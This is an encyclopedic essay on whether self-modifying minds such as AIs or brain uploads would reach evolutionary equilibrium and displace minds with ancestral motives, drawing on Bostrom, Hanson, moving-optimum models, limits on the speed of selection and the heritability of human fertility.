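# Whether self-modifying minds would reach evolutionary equilibrium and outcompete minds with ancestral motivations

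## The claim, its terms and its premises

Evolution gave humans their basic motives, including the desires for food, sex and status and the desire to care for children. Natural selection favoured these motives because, in past conditions, people who had them left more descendants. Selection takes many generations to change them, but living conditions now change within one. Several writers have argued that minds able to rewrite themselves, which might be artificial intelligences, software copies of human brains or heavily altered humans, would match their motives to current conditions almost at once and, in time, displace the minds that kept the old ones. The argument took shape in the 1990s and early 2000s and draws on evolutionary biology, game theory and economics.

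The claim starts from the premise that most people have no great desire for reproductive success as such. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses this premise in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) to explain why people have fewer children than they could. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would probably do best to give all the sperm he could to sperm banks, and a woman with the same aim would do best to become an egg donor. Almost nobody does this. Couples in rich countries often have far fewer children than they could support, although welfare programmes would keep alive any further children they could not. In Bostrom's account, people want sex, and many want to bring up children, and before contraception those desires were enough to make people reproduce.

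Fitness here means the long-run rate at which a type of mind multiplies or gains resources relative to its rivals. Ancestral motivations are the desires that past selection shaped and that aided reproduction in past conditions. A population is in evolutionary disequilibrium when its prevailing motives do not maximise fitness under current conditions. Bostrom uses the phrase to describe the present state of human nature. It is not a criticism, since a couple who stop at one child may be getting exactly what they want.

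Bostrom also proposed a thought experiment in which technology and social organisation stayed as they are now. He expected human preferences to shift towards those that lead people to have more children under these conditions. People might come to want descendants for their own sake, or acquire a strong instinctive aversion to birth control. Cultural change might raise fertility sooner than genetic change, by spreading beliefs that favour large families. The example assumes fixed conditions because preferences need time to adapt to them.

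### Equilibrium and three things that resemble it

Let r(i) be the long-run growth rate of type i, given current conditions and the current mix of types. A population is in evolutionary equilibrium when every type in it grows at the same rate R, and no available variant j has r(j) greater than R. Selection then no longer changes the mix of types. A population could be in equilibrium with respect to every variant that genetic mutation can produce, and leave equilibrium when its members learn to edit their own motives, because more variants are then available.

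Evolutionary equilibrium need not lie at the highest point of a fixed fitness landscape, because a strategy's payoff can depend on what everyone else is doing. The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price showed this in 1973 with the Hawk-Dove game, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) sets out in full. Two animals compete for a resource worth V. Hawks fight until one side retreats or is injured, which lowers its payoff by C. Doves retreat from Hawks and share with each other. If V is 2 and C is 4, selection stops changing the mix when half the animals are Hawks, and each type then earns an average of 0.5 per meeting. In a population of only Doves, each would earn 1 per meeting, but a single Hawk among them would earn 2, so Hawks would spread.

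Evolutionary stability is a stricter condition than equilibrium. Let π(x|y) be the payoff of playing x against y. A strategy σ is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative μ, either π(σ|σ) > π(μ|σ), or the two are equal and π(σ|μ) > π(μ|μ). A rare newcomer therefore either does worse against the established strategy or, if it does equally well there, does worse against other newcomers than the established strategy does. Suppose two players of A earn 2 each when they meet, and every other pairing earns 1 each. A population of B-players is in equilibrium, because a lone A-player earns 1 like everybody else and selection favors neither strategy. But B is not evolutionarily stable, because once a second A-player appears, the two earn 2 when they meet and A takes over.

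Even true evolutionary stability protects a population only against small groups of invaders. It is mathematically equivalent to the existence of a threshold share of the population below which every kind of invader does worse than the incumbents. The assumption that invaders start out rare is fair for genetic mutants, which appear one at a time, but doubtful for software minds, because a large block of copies could switch strategy at once.

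Equilibrium can also be confused with steady pursuit of a moving optimum. Suppose the best value of some trait rises by one unit a year, and a population follows it ten units behind. The population's lag, the distance between its average trait and the optimum, never changes, so it can seem to be at equilibrium. Yet selection acts every year, and a variant only nine units behind would spread. *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes*, a review of the field, credits Ville Mustonen and Michael Lässig with the formal theory of such cases, in which adaptation to a fluctuating environment is inherently a non-equilibrium process. The outcome depends on how fast the environment changes relative to the population's capacity to respond. A mind that rewrites itself quickly might keep up with change better than its rivals without ever reaching equilibrium.

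### What counts as self-modification

A self-modifying mind can deliberately change its own motives or ways of thinking and pass the changes to its copies or successors. Inheritance is part of the definition because selection acts on lineages, and a change that isn't passed on does little to help a lineage.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) defines self-modification formally. In standard models of decision-making, an agent's actions affect only the world outside it. In this paper's model, the agent chooses at each step both an action in the world and the policy it will follow from the next step on. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history of experience. An agent that always picks its present policy again is non-modifying. In another version of the model, the agent chooses its next utility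 function, the measure by which it ranks outcomes, and so decides what it will want. This version more closely matches a mind that discards its ancestral motivations. Both versions are heavily idealised because they let the agent make any change at any moment, whereas humans, as Everitt and colleagues observe, can so far make only crude changes to their own brains.

Ordinary learning falls outside this definition. A program using Q-learning, a standard method for improving estimates of which action yields the most reward in each situation, behaves very differently after a million trials, but it uses the same rule throughout to turn experience into action. Similarly, a diner who avoids a restaurant after a bad meal has learned something but still wants the same things from a meal. Redesign from outside does not count either. A breeder who selects for tame dogs changes the dogs' motives to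 suit the breeder. Developers could produce highly competitive minds in much the same way, without those minds choosing anything about themselves.

Fast copying is easy to mistake for self-modification, mainly because the literature discusses both under the heading of uploads. An upload, or emulation, is a hypothetical software copy of a particular human brain. Technicians would make one by freezing the brain, scanning it slice by slice and simulating the reconstructed network of neurons on a computer. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson compared this to moving a program to a new kind of machine, which a programmer can do without understanding how the program works.

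Uploads might copy themselves long before anyone, including the uploads, knew how to rewrite them. Bostrom wrote that human population growth is limited by people's modest interest in having children and by the time that pregnancy and growing up take. Copying removes the biological limit, and he thought an upload population might double in days or less. Self-modification would remove the motivational limit. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, also listed the two abilities as separate advantages, and described a problem that either could solve. If an upload grew bored at work, its brain state could be edited to remove the boredom, or its employer could save a copy while the upload was fresh and restart that copy whenever the working one flagged. The second method avoids boredom without changing the upload's motives.

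### Two senses of "outcompeted"

Bostrom distinguished two senses of "outcompete". In the harsher sense, the fitter type gradually obtains the other type's resources, and the losers die out. In the milder sense, the less fit type survives, perhaps without shrinking in number, but its share of the population and of total wealth keeps falling. For example, if two types start at equal size and one grows at 1 per cent a year and the other at 2 per cent, then after 500 years the slower type would be about 145 times as numerous as at the start, but it would make up less than 1 per cent of the total.

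The milder outcome requires only a lasting fitness gap, meaning a difference in long-run growth rate between the two types. Extinction also requires the faster type to take or use up what the slower one lives on. Bostrom questioned whether the slower type could keep its property indefinitely, and he regarded even the milder outcome as a disaster because the winners would consume resources that others could have put to better use. Hanson was less alarmed, since in his account people who upload but decline to copy themselves could stay wealthy and become effectively immortal, and would leave behind a "rich but marginalized lineage".

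### The argument in six premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Ancestral motivations fit current conditions badly, so minds that have them grow more slowly than they could.
2. Biological selection corrects the misfit too slowly to keep up with changing conditions.
3. Self-modifying minds can correct it fast.
4. Enough minds would in fact make such changes and keep them.
5. Unmodified minds, those that keep their ancestral motivations whatever tools or helpers they use, cannot get the same benefit another way.
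6. Nothing halts the contest before the fitness gap tells.

If all six premises hold, self-modifying minds outcompete minds with ancestral motivations, at least in the milder sense. The premises about misfit and speed show only that a gap could open between the two groups. For a gap to exist, some minds must choose to modify themselves, and the others must fail to match them by other means, such as patiently imitating the behaviour that wins.

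How many minds are "enough" depends on how fast they multiply. Bostrom argued that fitness-maximising variants would prevail even if they began as a minority, and Hanson argued that a few contract lawyers willing to copy themselves freely could drive down wages throughout their profession. So a handful might be enough, provided their successors kept the change. The premise that nothing stops the competition is easier to challenge. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* identifies three conditions that might make it false: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a defensive advantage so strong that a community could ignore its competitors. But competition could have effects before anyone loses, because, as Bostrom pointed out, groups that foresaw defeat might give up their leisure and play in advance.

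### Who advanced it, and what each claimed

John Stewart gave the fullest early statement of the claim in his 2001 paper *Future Psychological Evolution*. He described human motives as proxies for evolutionary success that blind genetic selection had fitted to past conditions. He predicted that "self-evolving" people would use foresight to work out which actions serve evolutionary success, then train themselves to find those actions satisfying. In competitive settings such as markets, they would beat people who could not manage their own motives, and the gap would widen as knowledge grew.

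Stewart proposed to bring about this change through self-observation and visualisation exercises from the school of the spiritual teacher G. I. Gurdjieff. He conceded that very few practitioners reported lasting success, and left open whether the change would ever spread widely. His argument also has a gap. In a market, his self-managers become more successful at whatever goals they already have. He called it "a very small step" from there to pursuing evolutionary success, but people who can find satisfaction in any goal could just as easily settle on one that leaves no descendants.

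Bostrom described uploads that buy specialised modules to handle arithmetic, then language, then decisions about their own lives, until little of the original mind remains. He argued that competition might favour these uploads, but he did not forecast that it would. He wanted to undermine confidence that evolution leads to good outcomes by default.

Hanson reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. He held that the world now changes too fast for Darwinian evolution to catch up, and that copying minds would let it do so. Lenders would speed this up by finding the few capable people with the most extreme and pliable values and financing their copies. The winners could therefore be unmodified minds, copied from a few humans whose ordinary inheritance happened to suit the work. Hanson's argument supports the view that typical human motives would lose out, but counts against the view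 that this requires self-modification.

Robin Hanson returned to the subject on his blog, Overcoming Bias. In *This is the Dream Time* (2009), he described the current era as a brief period of non-adaptive values between better-adapted ancestors and better-adapted descendants. In *On Evolved Values* (2021), he predicted that those descendants would directly value having descendants. Fifteen years after the 2009 essay, he admitted on the blog that he had given little thought to how hard and painful a return to adaptive behaviour might be.

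Self-modifying minds could win without reaching equilibrium, or reach it without winning. Rock-paper-scissors has no evolutionarily stable strategy. Paper-players overrun a population that plays only rock, scissors-players can then overrun them, and rock can come back. Self-modifying minds might likewise replace unmodified ones and then keep replacing one another. Alternatively, modified and unmodified minds could coexist at equal growth rates, as Hawks and Doves do. A singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could also bring about coexistence deliberately; Bostrom suggested taxing the more competitive kinds of mind and subsidising the others. The six premises bear only on whether self-modifying minds would win. Equilibrium would also require conditions, including the behaviour of rival self-modifiers, to stay stable long enough for the changes to converge.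 Assadi thought a lasting equilibrium plausible if technology eventually stagnates.

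## How fast biological evolution can follow a changing world

The argument's second premise is that natural selection corrects badly fitting motives too slowly to keep up with changing conditions. Biologists have studied whether animals and plants can evolve fast enough to keep up, mostly to learn which species can survive a warming climate. Much of their theory starts from the moving-optimum model, which Kopp and Matuszewski (2013) describe step by step in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*.

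### Why a population trails behind

The model describes a single trait that varies continuously and depends on many genes, each with a small effect. Body size is a typical example, and the strength of a desire might be another. At any moment the trait has an optimum value, and individuals leave fewer surviving offspring the further they are from it, a pattern called stabilising selection. The optimum then starts to move.

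An equation from the evolutionary biologist Russell Lande gives the population's response:

change in average trait per generation = genetic variance × selection gradient

Genetic variance is the part of the variation in a trait that children inherit from their parents. The selection gradient measures how steeply the logarithm of average fitness changes with the average trait. Selection shifts the average trait in the next generation only if children inherit some of the variation and the gradient is not zero.

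When fitness falls away from the optimum along a bell-shaped curve, the selection gradient equals the lag divided by the sum of the genetic variance and a number V, the width of stabilising selection. V is large when individuals can stray far from the optimum at little cost. Each generation, the population therefore closes a fixed fraction s of its distance from the optimum, where

s = genetic variance / (genetic variance + V)

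Suppose the population starts at the optimum, which then moves by an amount k every generation. At first there is almost no selection to respond to, so the population slips behind. As the distance grows, selection becomes stronger and the response larger, until the population is also moving by k per generation. From then on s × lag = k, and the lag stays constant at

lag = k/s

For example, if a trait has a variance of 1, half of it genetic, and V is 49.5, then s is 0.5/50, or 0.01. The population therefore closes 1 per cent of the gap each generation. If the optimum moves by 0.02 standard deviations per generation, the population eventually trails it by 2 standard deviations. The lag builds up slowly, reaching only about 1.3 standard deviations after 100 generations.

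A population that trails the optimum leaves fewer offspring. The loss of average fitness is roughly the square of the lag divided by twice the sum of the genetic variance and V. Because the lag is proportional to k, the loss grows roughly with k squared. In the example, the 2-standard-deviation lag lowers average fitness by about 4 per cent per generation. If the optimum moved twice as fast, the loss would be about 15 per cent, and if it moved a tenth as fast, only 0.04 per cent. A rival type that followed the optimum perfectly, but was otherwise the same, would gain about as much as the population loses. Faster adaptation therefore gives a large advantage only when the optimum moves quickly.

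If V is large, individuals far from the optimum lose little fitness, but selection is so weak that the population falls far behind the optimum before it begins to keep pace. Kopp and Matuszewski point out that, for the same genetic variance, the population's average fitness can end up lower than under stronger selection. A desire that only slightly affected family size could become badly out of date in this way.

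Conditions can also change once and then stay the same, and the arrival of reliable contraception may be closer to this case than to a steady trend. After such a change, the population approaches the new optimum more and more slowly, because selection weakens as the gap closes. With an s of 0.01, the gap halves about every 70 generations, or about 1,700 years for humans.

### When the optimum moves too fast

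A population can tolerate a lag as long as its members still replace themselves. The critical rate is the fastest change at which they can do so, and it equals s multiplied by the largest lag the population can tolerate. If the population in the example would grow by 10 per cent per generation at the optimum, it could tolerate a lag of about 3.1 standard deviations, so its critical rate would be about 0.031 standard deviations per generation. Above that rate the population shrinks and loses genetic variation, which slows its response further, and extinction usually follows quickly. In a contest between kinds of mind, however, the lag may matter at rates well below the critical rate, because a lineage's share of the population can fall long before its numbers do.

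Chevin, Lande and Mace (2010) explain in *Adaptation, Plasticity, and Extinction in a Changing Environment* that when conditions change at a given rate per year, species with longer generations must evolve further in each generation to keep up. If the optimum for some human trait moved by a tenth of a standard deviation per decade, it would move by about a quarter of a standard deviation per generation.

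That is faster than most estimates of what a population can sustain. In 1995 Reinhard Bürger and Michael Lynch put the typical maximum at about 10 per cent of a standard deviation per generation, and thought it might be as low as 1 per cent. In December 2025 Pagel, Gardner and Meade tried to narrow the range in *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change*. They simulated 120,000 populations of 1,000 individuals each. For each population they randomly drew the trait's heritability and variance, the supply of new mutations, the strength of selection and the speed of environmental change, guided by measurements from real species. Conditions stayed stable for 10,000 generations, then the trait's optimum value moved steadily until the population died out or had lasted another 240,000 generations.

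Only about 5 per cent of the populations lasted to the end. That share depends heavily on the speeds Pagel and colleagues tried, often around one standard deviation per generation, so the pace of the survivors is more informative. Their median rate of change was about 3 per cent of a standard deviation per generation, and the middle half ranged from 1.1 to 6.6 per cent. Survivors also received about twice as much new variation from mutation as the other populations, and correcting for this lowered the median to 1.9 per cent. A separate calculation from the theory of the critical rate gave 2.2 per cent. Pagel and colleagues concluded that most species can sustain no more than about 2 to 4 per cent.

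At 3 per cent of a standard deviation per generation, a trait takes about 33 generations to move by one standard deviation, or some 800 years in humans. One standard deviation is the distance between an average person and someone who exceeds about 84 per cent of the population. So at the fastest pace a typical species could keep up, a desire of average strength in the year 1200 would seem noticeably weak or strong today, but hardly alien.

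This is a rough guide to human motives, since the simulations used measurements of wild plants and animals. The human figure could be higher. Kopp and Matuszewski report that genetic variance can rise up to fourfold in large populations once the optimum starts to move, and there are now about eight billion people. It could also be far lower, because selection changes a motive only if people inherit differences in it and those differences affect how many children they have. In rich countries, where nearly all children survive, selection acts mainly through differences in family size.

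Selection can change traits much faster for a while. Breeders have shifted the number of bristles on fruit flies by about 0.2 standard deviations per generation for 75 to 90 generations. According to Pagel and colleagues, such experiments typically remove 80 to 95 per cent of each generation and then restore the population to its original size. In one drought, the beaks of a population of Darwin's finches changed by 0.66 standard deviations, but 85 per cent of the birds died. Hoshino, Nagayama and colleagues (2023) express the general reason for this connection between speed and loss as an inequality in *A geometric speed limit for acceleration by natural selection in evolutionary processes*. The average of any trait, measured in its own standard deviations, cannot move faster than the standard deviation of growth rates in the population, so rapid evolution requires very unequal reproduction.

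### How much selection can change at once

Some human motives presumably share genes. When selection acts on one trait, shared genes can move another away from its best value and keep it there for as long as that selection continues. Shared genes can therefore slow adaptation, but they speed it up when selection favors a direction in which the traits already vary together.

Other theorists have tried to work out how much selection can change in total, whatever the number of traits, by measuring the change as information. One bit of information settles a choice between two equally likely alternatives. These theorists started from J. B. S. Haldane's work on the cost of selection, which is the number of "selective deaths" (individuals that die or fail to reproduce because of their genes) needed to spread a new gene variant through a population. Haldane showed that this number does not depend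 on the strength of selection, because weaker selection causes fewer of these deaths per generation but needs more generations. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (de Vladar and Barton, 2011) credits the geneticist Motoo Kimura with pointing out that Haldane's cost is exactly the information gained when the variant takes over.

Kimura estimated that selection can add at most about one bit of information to the genome per generation, taking a generation as the time in which a population doubles. If a population doubles and half its members then die, selection can at best rule out half the possibilities, which is one bit.

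Robert Worden published a similar limit in 1995 and defended it in a postscript to *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022). He counted only information that shows in bodies and behaviour. For example, a population in which half the people have blue eyes and half have brown gains one bit if everyone's eyes become blue. He argued that if couples have N children on average, the long-run gain is at most about log₂(N/2) bits per generation, with or without sexual reproduction. That is one bit for four children and two bits for eight. He inferred that the human brain can hold only a few per cent more design information than other primates' brains. If so, most of the machinery behind human motives must be much older than our species.

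In 1999 the physicist David MacKay had estimated a very different rate for sexual species. In his model, a genome consists of n positions, each good or bad, and an individual's fitness is the number of good ones. A random population averages n/2 good positions, with a spread of the order of √n. Each generation the population doubles and the fitter half survives, which raises the average by an amount comparable to the spread. Recombination, the shuffling of parents' genes in their children, then restores the spread, so the next generation can make a similar gain. The population gains information at a rate of the order of √n bits per generation, against about one bit without recombination. For a genome of 100 million bits, that would be about 10,000 bits per generation.

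Worden replied that MacKay's way of adding up fitness is absurd for real organisms, because many parts of an eye have to work together and one broken step can stop a whole chain of chemical reactions. In his example, an innovation needs 40 bits and evolves in ten stages of four bits, each raising fitness by 2 per cent. About one individual in 16 would have the first four bits by chance, and their descendants would need roughly 130 generations to make up half the population. Ten such stages take 1,300 generations, or 0.03 bits per generation.

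The calculation depends on the ten stages happening one after another, as they must if each change is useful only once the previous one is in place. But if the changes are useful independently, they can all spread during the same 130 generations, and recombination can bring them together in the same descendants. Sex therefore relaxes the limit more when genes contribute more separately to fitness. MacKay assumed that their contributions are almost completely separate, while Worden thought the opposite was closer to the truth for complex organs. If the strength of a desire depends on many genes of small effect, it may be closer to MacKay's case than the design of an eye is.

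A later theorem explains much of the disagreement. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) measures how unequally selection distributes reproduction, a quantity it calls the cost of selection. It proves that the information gained per generation cannot exceed this inequality multiplied by the population size, or by twice the population size when selection acts on both parents. If couples can have at most four children and the population is stable, the inequality cannot exceed one bit per generation, the same figure as Worden's limit for that family size. But one bit of inequality can yield as many bits of information as there are individuals if selection on each gene is weak, and only one bit if selection is very strong. Strong selection mostly speeds up a variant's spread, whereas under weak selection a variant's frequency changes mostly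 by chance and selection only shifts the odds. Kimura and Worden reached stricter limits because their models left out chance.

Hledík and colleagues also simulated populations in which each good gene multiplied fitness instead of adding to it. With free recombination and weak selection, the genes still behaved almost as if they were independent. So Worden's point that fitness multiplies is not enough to establish the strict limit. He needs the stronger claim that genes are useless without one another. But the higher limit does not make any single trait evolve quickly, because each one closes only a fraction s of its gap per generation. The slow response of each trait supports premise two better than a limit on total information does.

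Worden also complained that MacKay had never properly defined the information that selection creates. *How Can We Measure the Information Created by Natural Selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) proposes a definition based on the number of possible types of organism, Ω, and the number of those types, Q, that would be at least as fit as the observed one in its environment. The information is about log₂(Ω/Q) bits, with an error of less than four bits. If only one possible type in a billion would be at least as fit, the information is about 30 bits.

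The usual alternative is to count the positions in the genome at which selection weeds out changes. Peck and Waxman use a model in which every position affects every other to show how badly this can go wrong. Evolution stops after about 17 beneficial mutations in a genome of 5 million positions, because any further single change would do harm. Counting positions would give 10 million bits of information from selection, although nearly the whole genome is still the random sequence it started with. Their own measure, Q, depends on the present environment, so an organism can lose information without any change in its genes, as in evolutionary disequilibrium, when conditions change and more of the possible types would now do better.

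If Hanson's lenders chose one person out of eight billion to copy, that would be about 33 bits of selection in a single step. This is far more than Kimura's limit allows in a generation, because the person chosen can have billions of descendants. But the lenders would still only be picking the best of the motives that people already have.

### Flexibility and culture

These limits do not apply to changes in behaviour that need no new genes. Phenotypic plasticity is an individual's ability to develop or behave differently in different conditions. Great tits, for example, lay their eggs earlier in warm springs, when caterpillars also appear earlier. Over 60 years, the average laying date in one population advanced by about 0.02 standard deviations a year, or 4 to 6 per cent of a standard deviation per generation. This is at or above the rate that Pagel and colleagues think genes can sustain.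 The field researchers attribute the trend to plasticity.

In the model of Chevin and colleagues, plasticity raises the critical rate, and raises it more when individuals' adjustments come closer to matching the shift in the optimum. According to one calculation cited by Pagel and colleagues, great tits could cope with warming of nearly 0.5°C a year with their present plasticity, but only 0.028°C a year without it. Plasticity has drawbacks, however, and if these are large enough an intermediate amount is best. It also depends on a cue that continues to predict the optimum, and a strong response to an unreliable cue can do harm.

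Culture is another way to pass on such adjustments, and people can learn from their contemporaries as well as their parents. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault, 2012) compared 573 rates of change in artefacts, such as the length of arrowheads and the thickness of pots, with 503 rates of change in animal bodies. It measured both in darwins, where one darwin is a change by a factor of about 2.7 per million years. Measured rates fall as the period of observation gets longer, partly because reversals cancel out, so the rates should be compared over equal periods. Over one year, the typical rate was 21,989 darwins for artefacts and 14,707 for animals, a ratio of only 1.5. Over 1,000 years, the rates were 348.5 and 60.9, so culture was nearly six times as fast. At those rates, a typical measurement of an artefact changes by about 42 per cent in 1,000 years, and a typical measurement of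 an animal by about 6 per cent.

Many of the animals had much shorter generations than humans. When Perreault measured change per generation, counting a human generation as 20 years, culture changed faster than the animals evolved over every period he examined. His data cover tools and buildings, so they show how fast people's ways of doing things can change, and only indirectly how fast their aims can change.

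Other measurements give culture a smaller lead. Leroi, a professor at Imperial College London, and his colleagues found that modern culture, including pop music, novels and cars, changes at about the same pace as many animal populations. But as Scientific American reported, biologists had studied those animals "precisely in the hope" of seeing evolution happen, so those populations probably evolve faster than most. Cultural change also comes in bursts. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (2025) tracks how often players chose each opening move. These frequencies changed more from year to year after the internet arrived. The yearly changes peaked briefly after the Go-playing program AlphaGo's victory, then slowed again.

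*Did Down‐Regulated Instincts Enable Human Gene‐Culture Coevolution?* (2025) hypothesises that human instincts weakened over time as learned behaviour took over their functions. But learning may also slow genetic change. In the moving-optimum model, plasticity brings behaviour closer to the optimum, which weakens selection on the underlying genes, so they evolve more slowly. Customs that let people live well under new conditions could likewise preserve the ancestral motivations they compensate for.

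## Why evolved motives are stand-ins for fitness, and how well they fit today

The argument's first premise is that selection left people with motives that fit present conditions badly. If that is false, the slowness of selection doesn't matter to the argument. If people wanted as many descendants as possible, a change in conditions would matter less, because they could look for new ways to have them. Instead, they mostly want food, sex, status and a few children to look after. Several economists have asked why selection favoured motives that promote reproduction only indirectly, and their answers also suggest when those motives should fail to promote it.

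### Inherited and local knowledge

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, explain evolved motives as a way to combine inherited information with what the individual can observe. Ancestors who liked eating left more descendants than those who did not, so a taste for food amounts to inherited information that food is good for survival. This would be hard for an individual to discover alone, but only the individual can see where the food is today.

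Let y be a person's number of offspring, x the action the person chooses, s the information that selection has built up, and t what the person can observe. Someone who wanted only offspring, and knew only t, would often choose wrongly. Rayo and Robson prove that, under certain assumptions about how actions affect fitness, a person will choose as well as somebody who knew both s and t by maximising

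U = y + α(x, s)

where α is an inherited liking or dislike for the action itself. Such a person seems to give up expected offspring for the sake of, say, more food. In past conditions the sacrifice is only apparent, because the person underestimates how much food helps and the liking makes up the difference. It becomes real when s goes out of date.

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, had worked out when a direct desire for descendants would be better. In their model, a person can either eat some food or pass it up, and each choice gives some chance of surviving to reproduce. The person sees an unreliable signal of each chance and has to turn every signal into an estimate by the same rule, since selection cannot equip a brain with a separate rule for every situation. Let Δ be the true difference between the two chances and δ the person's estimate of it.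 If success is worth 1 to the person and the pleasure of eating is worth w, the person eats whenever w + δ is above zero. The best value of w satisfies

E(Δ | δ = −w) = 0

where E is the average of Δ over all the cases in which the estimate is −w. In other words, people should feel undecided only when eating and abstaining are, on average, equally good. Pleasure is unnecessary (w = 0) only if people who think the two choices equal are right on average.

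Suppose people know exactly how likely they are to survive if they eat, and that this chance can be anything from 0 to 1. Their chance if they do not eat is always one in three, but they know nothing about it, so their guesses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. When the two chances look equal to them, eating actually gives an average chance of one half, so it is better by a sixth. The best strength for the desire to eat, w, is a third. The less reliable people's judgement is, the stronger the desire should be. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why nobody can choose to go without blinking for more than a few seconds.

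Desires like these override judgement, which was often useful in the past. A famine could follow many years of plenty, so an ancestor who decided that food was abundant and left a steak uneaten was often making a mistake. People in rich countries today still have the craving, even though leaving the steak is now usually the right decision.

Desires also speed up learning, as Robson (2001) argued in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* Someone who judged unfamiliar foods only by how they affected the number of children they had would get a handful of results in a lifetime, whereas judging by taste and hunger gives a result at every meal.

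Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, gives a more historical explanation in *Thou Art Godshatter*. Animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any could reason about distant consequences. They could not foresee that a child who ate fat in autumn was more likely to survive the winter, so selection favoured brains that found fat rewarding. When human ancestors began to reason, they reasoned about how to get more of the rewards they already had, because a small addition to an old brain is much more likely to evolve than a complete redesign.

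Yudkowsky thinks an animal could in principle be born wanting only descendants, with all the relevant knowledge built in. The economists treat inherited desires as roughly the best selection could do, given how little individuals know. Either way, selection acts only on the behaviour that motives produce. Robson and Samuelson (2026) explain in *The Evolutionary Foundations of Preferences* that preferences whose holders multiply fastest come to predominate. Stand-in motives therefore do as well as a well-informed desire for descendants as long as the things people want still lead to reproduction as reliably as they used to. When they no longer do, people who know enough to aim at descendants directly could do better.

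*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) compares inherited values with man-made targets such as test scores, which people often meet in ways that defeat their purpose. Selection removes organisms that systematically make such mistakes, so inherited values should have fewer loopholes. But selection takes many generations to close a loophole, and reliable contraception has existed for only a few.

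### Where the connection broke

For much of history, wealth and status led to more children. According to *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences*, about 15,000 wills left by Englishmen between the sixteenth and twentieth centuries show that the richest had nearly twice as many offspring as the poorest. Poorer families probably lost more of their children, and richer men found it easier to attract partners. After the Industrial Revolution, the relationship reversed across much of the world, and people with higher incomes had fewer children.

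The reversal is incomplete. Meitern and Hõrak (2025), in *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia*, used Estonia's population register to study people born between 1925 and 1977. Women with only primary education had on average 0.4 more children than women with higher education, and the gap was nearly one child among those born in 1959. But among men born since the 1950s, the better educated generally had more children. The register omits some fathers, and if most of them are poorly educated, it exaggerates the pattern among men.

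People's behaviour has also moved in the opposite direction to selection. Among Estonian mothers with primary education, a delay of one standard deviation in the first birth went with a drop in the number of children equal to about 30 per cent of the average for women born in the same year, compared with about 14 per cent among mothers with higher education. The delay need not be the cause, since some of these women may have started late because they wanted few children. Selection still favoured early motherhood, but the average age at first birth among women with higher education rose from 24.4 for those born in 1966 to 27.4 for those born in 1977. *Human Fertility, Molecular Genetics, and Natural Selection in Modern Societies* describes the same contradiction in Britain and the Netherlands, where genes that favour early births should be spreading, but women postponed their first births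 by four to five years over about 50 years.

### Whether selection will raise fertility again

Selection can close the gap only if some of the differences in family size are inherited. Heritability is the share of a trait's variation that genetic differences account for. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future* (Collins and Page, 2018) puts the heritability of fertility at 0.2 to 0.4 in countries that have completed the demographic transition, the shift from large families to small ones. Estimates from Danish twins were close to zero before the transition and reached 0.4 to 0.5 during it. One likely reason is that inherited differences in what people want begin to affect family size once they can choose how many children to have.

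*The Biodemography of Fertility* found other estimates ranging from zero to just over 40 per cent. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* favours about 15 per cent, based on a study of birth intervals that controlled for outside influences. *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans* describes a search among 785,604 Europeans that linked 43 regions of the genome to the number of children people had or to childlessness.

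*The Global Decline in Human Fertility* argues instead that modern conditions have wiped out selection for high fertility. A couple physically able to have 15 children may choose to have none, and a couple unable to conceive may have three with medical help. This is a good argument about the physical ability to have children, but it is much weaker for the desire to have them, because contraception makes family size depend more on that desire. One American study cited by Collins and Page estimated the heritability of desires, ideals and expectations about family size at 0.24 to 0.76.

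Collins and Page adjusted the United Nations' population forecast by assuming that fertility has a heritability of 0.3. Heritability raises fertility because large families contribute more than their share of the next generation. If women have two children on average, and family sizes vary as much as chance alone would make them, the average child grows up in a family of three. With this kind of variation, the average child's family always has one more child than the average woman has. A heritability of 0.3 therefore raises fertility by 0.3 children per woman in each 30-year generation, and a heritability of 0.15 would raise it by half as much. With a heritability of 0.3, the forecast for world fertility in 2100 is 2.21 children per woman instead of 1.82, and for Europe 2.46 instead of 1.83. World population reaches 12.4 billion instead of 11.3 billion.

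This would be fast evolution, about a fifth of a standard deviation per generation. Breeders have kept up a similar pace in fruit flies, so it is possible for three generations, but it is several times what Pagel and colleagues think wild species can sustain. In 2012, Collins and Richards proposed in *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population* that a recent rise in fertility in rich countries was the start of a broad return to above-replacement levels, but fertility has since fallen again in most of those countries.

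Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, object that the Collins and Page model has fertility always rising after the transition, which has not happened in rich countries over the past half-century. They also show that a population can shrink even if it includes a group with large families and most children take after their parents. Let F be the number of daughters an average woman in the high-fertility group has, and p the share of those daughters who also have large families. If nobody joins from outside, the group shrinks whenever

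p × F < 1

Without converts, a high-fertility group with 1.2 daughters per woman must keep more than 83 per cent of them to avoid shrinking. If it keeps fewer, converts may not make up the loss. In one example, the group keeps 80 per cent of its daughters, while other women have 0.33 daughters each, a quarter of whom join it. The whole population still shrinks by a little over 1 per cent per generation.

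Some groups have far more children than they need to replace themselves. The Amish, a traditional Christian community in North America, have about six children per family, so they would grow even if half their children left. Their numbers have roughly doubled every 20 years in recent decades. At that pace, today's population of some 400,000 would reach about 400 million in 200 years. The Amish have the same ancestral motivations as their neighbours, so customs alone can determine whether families are small or large.

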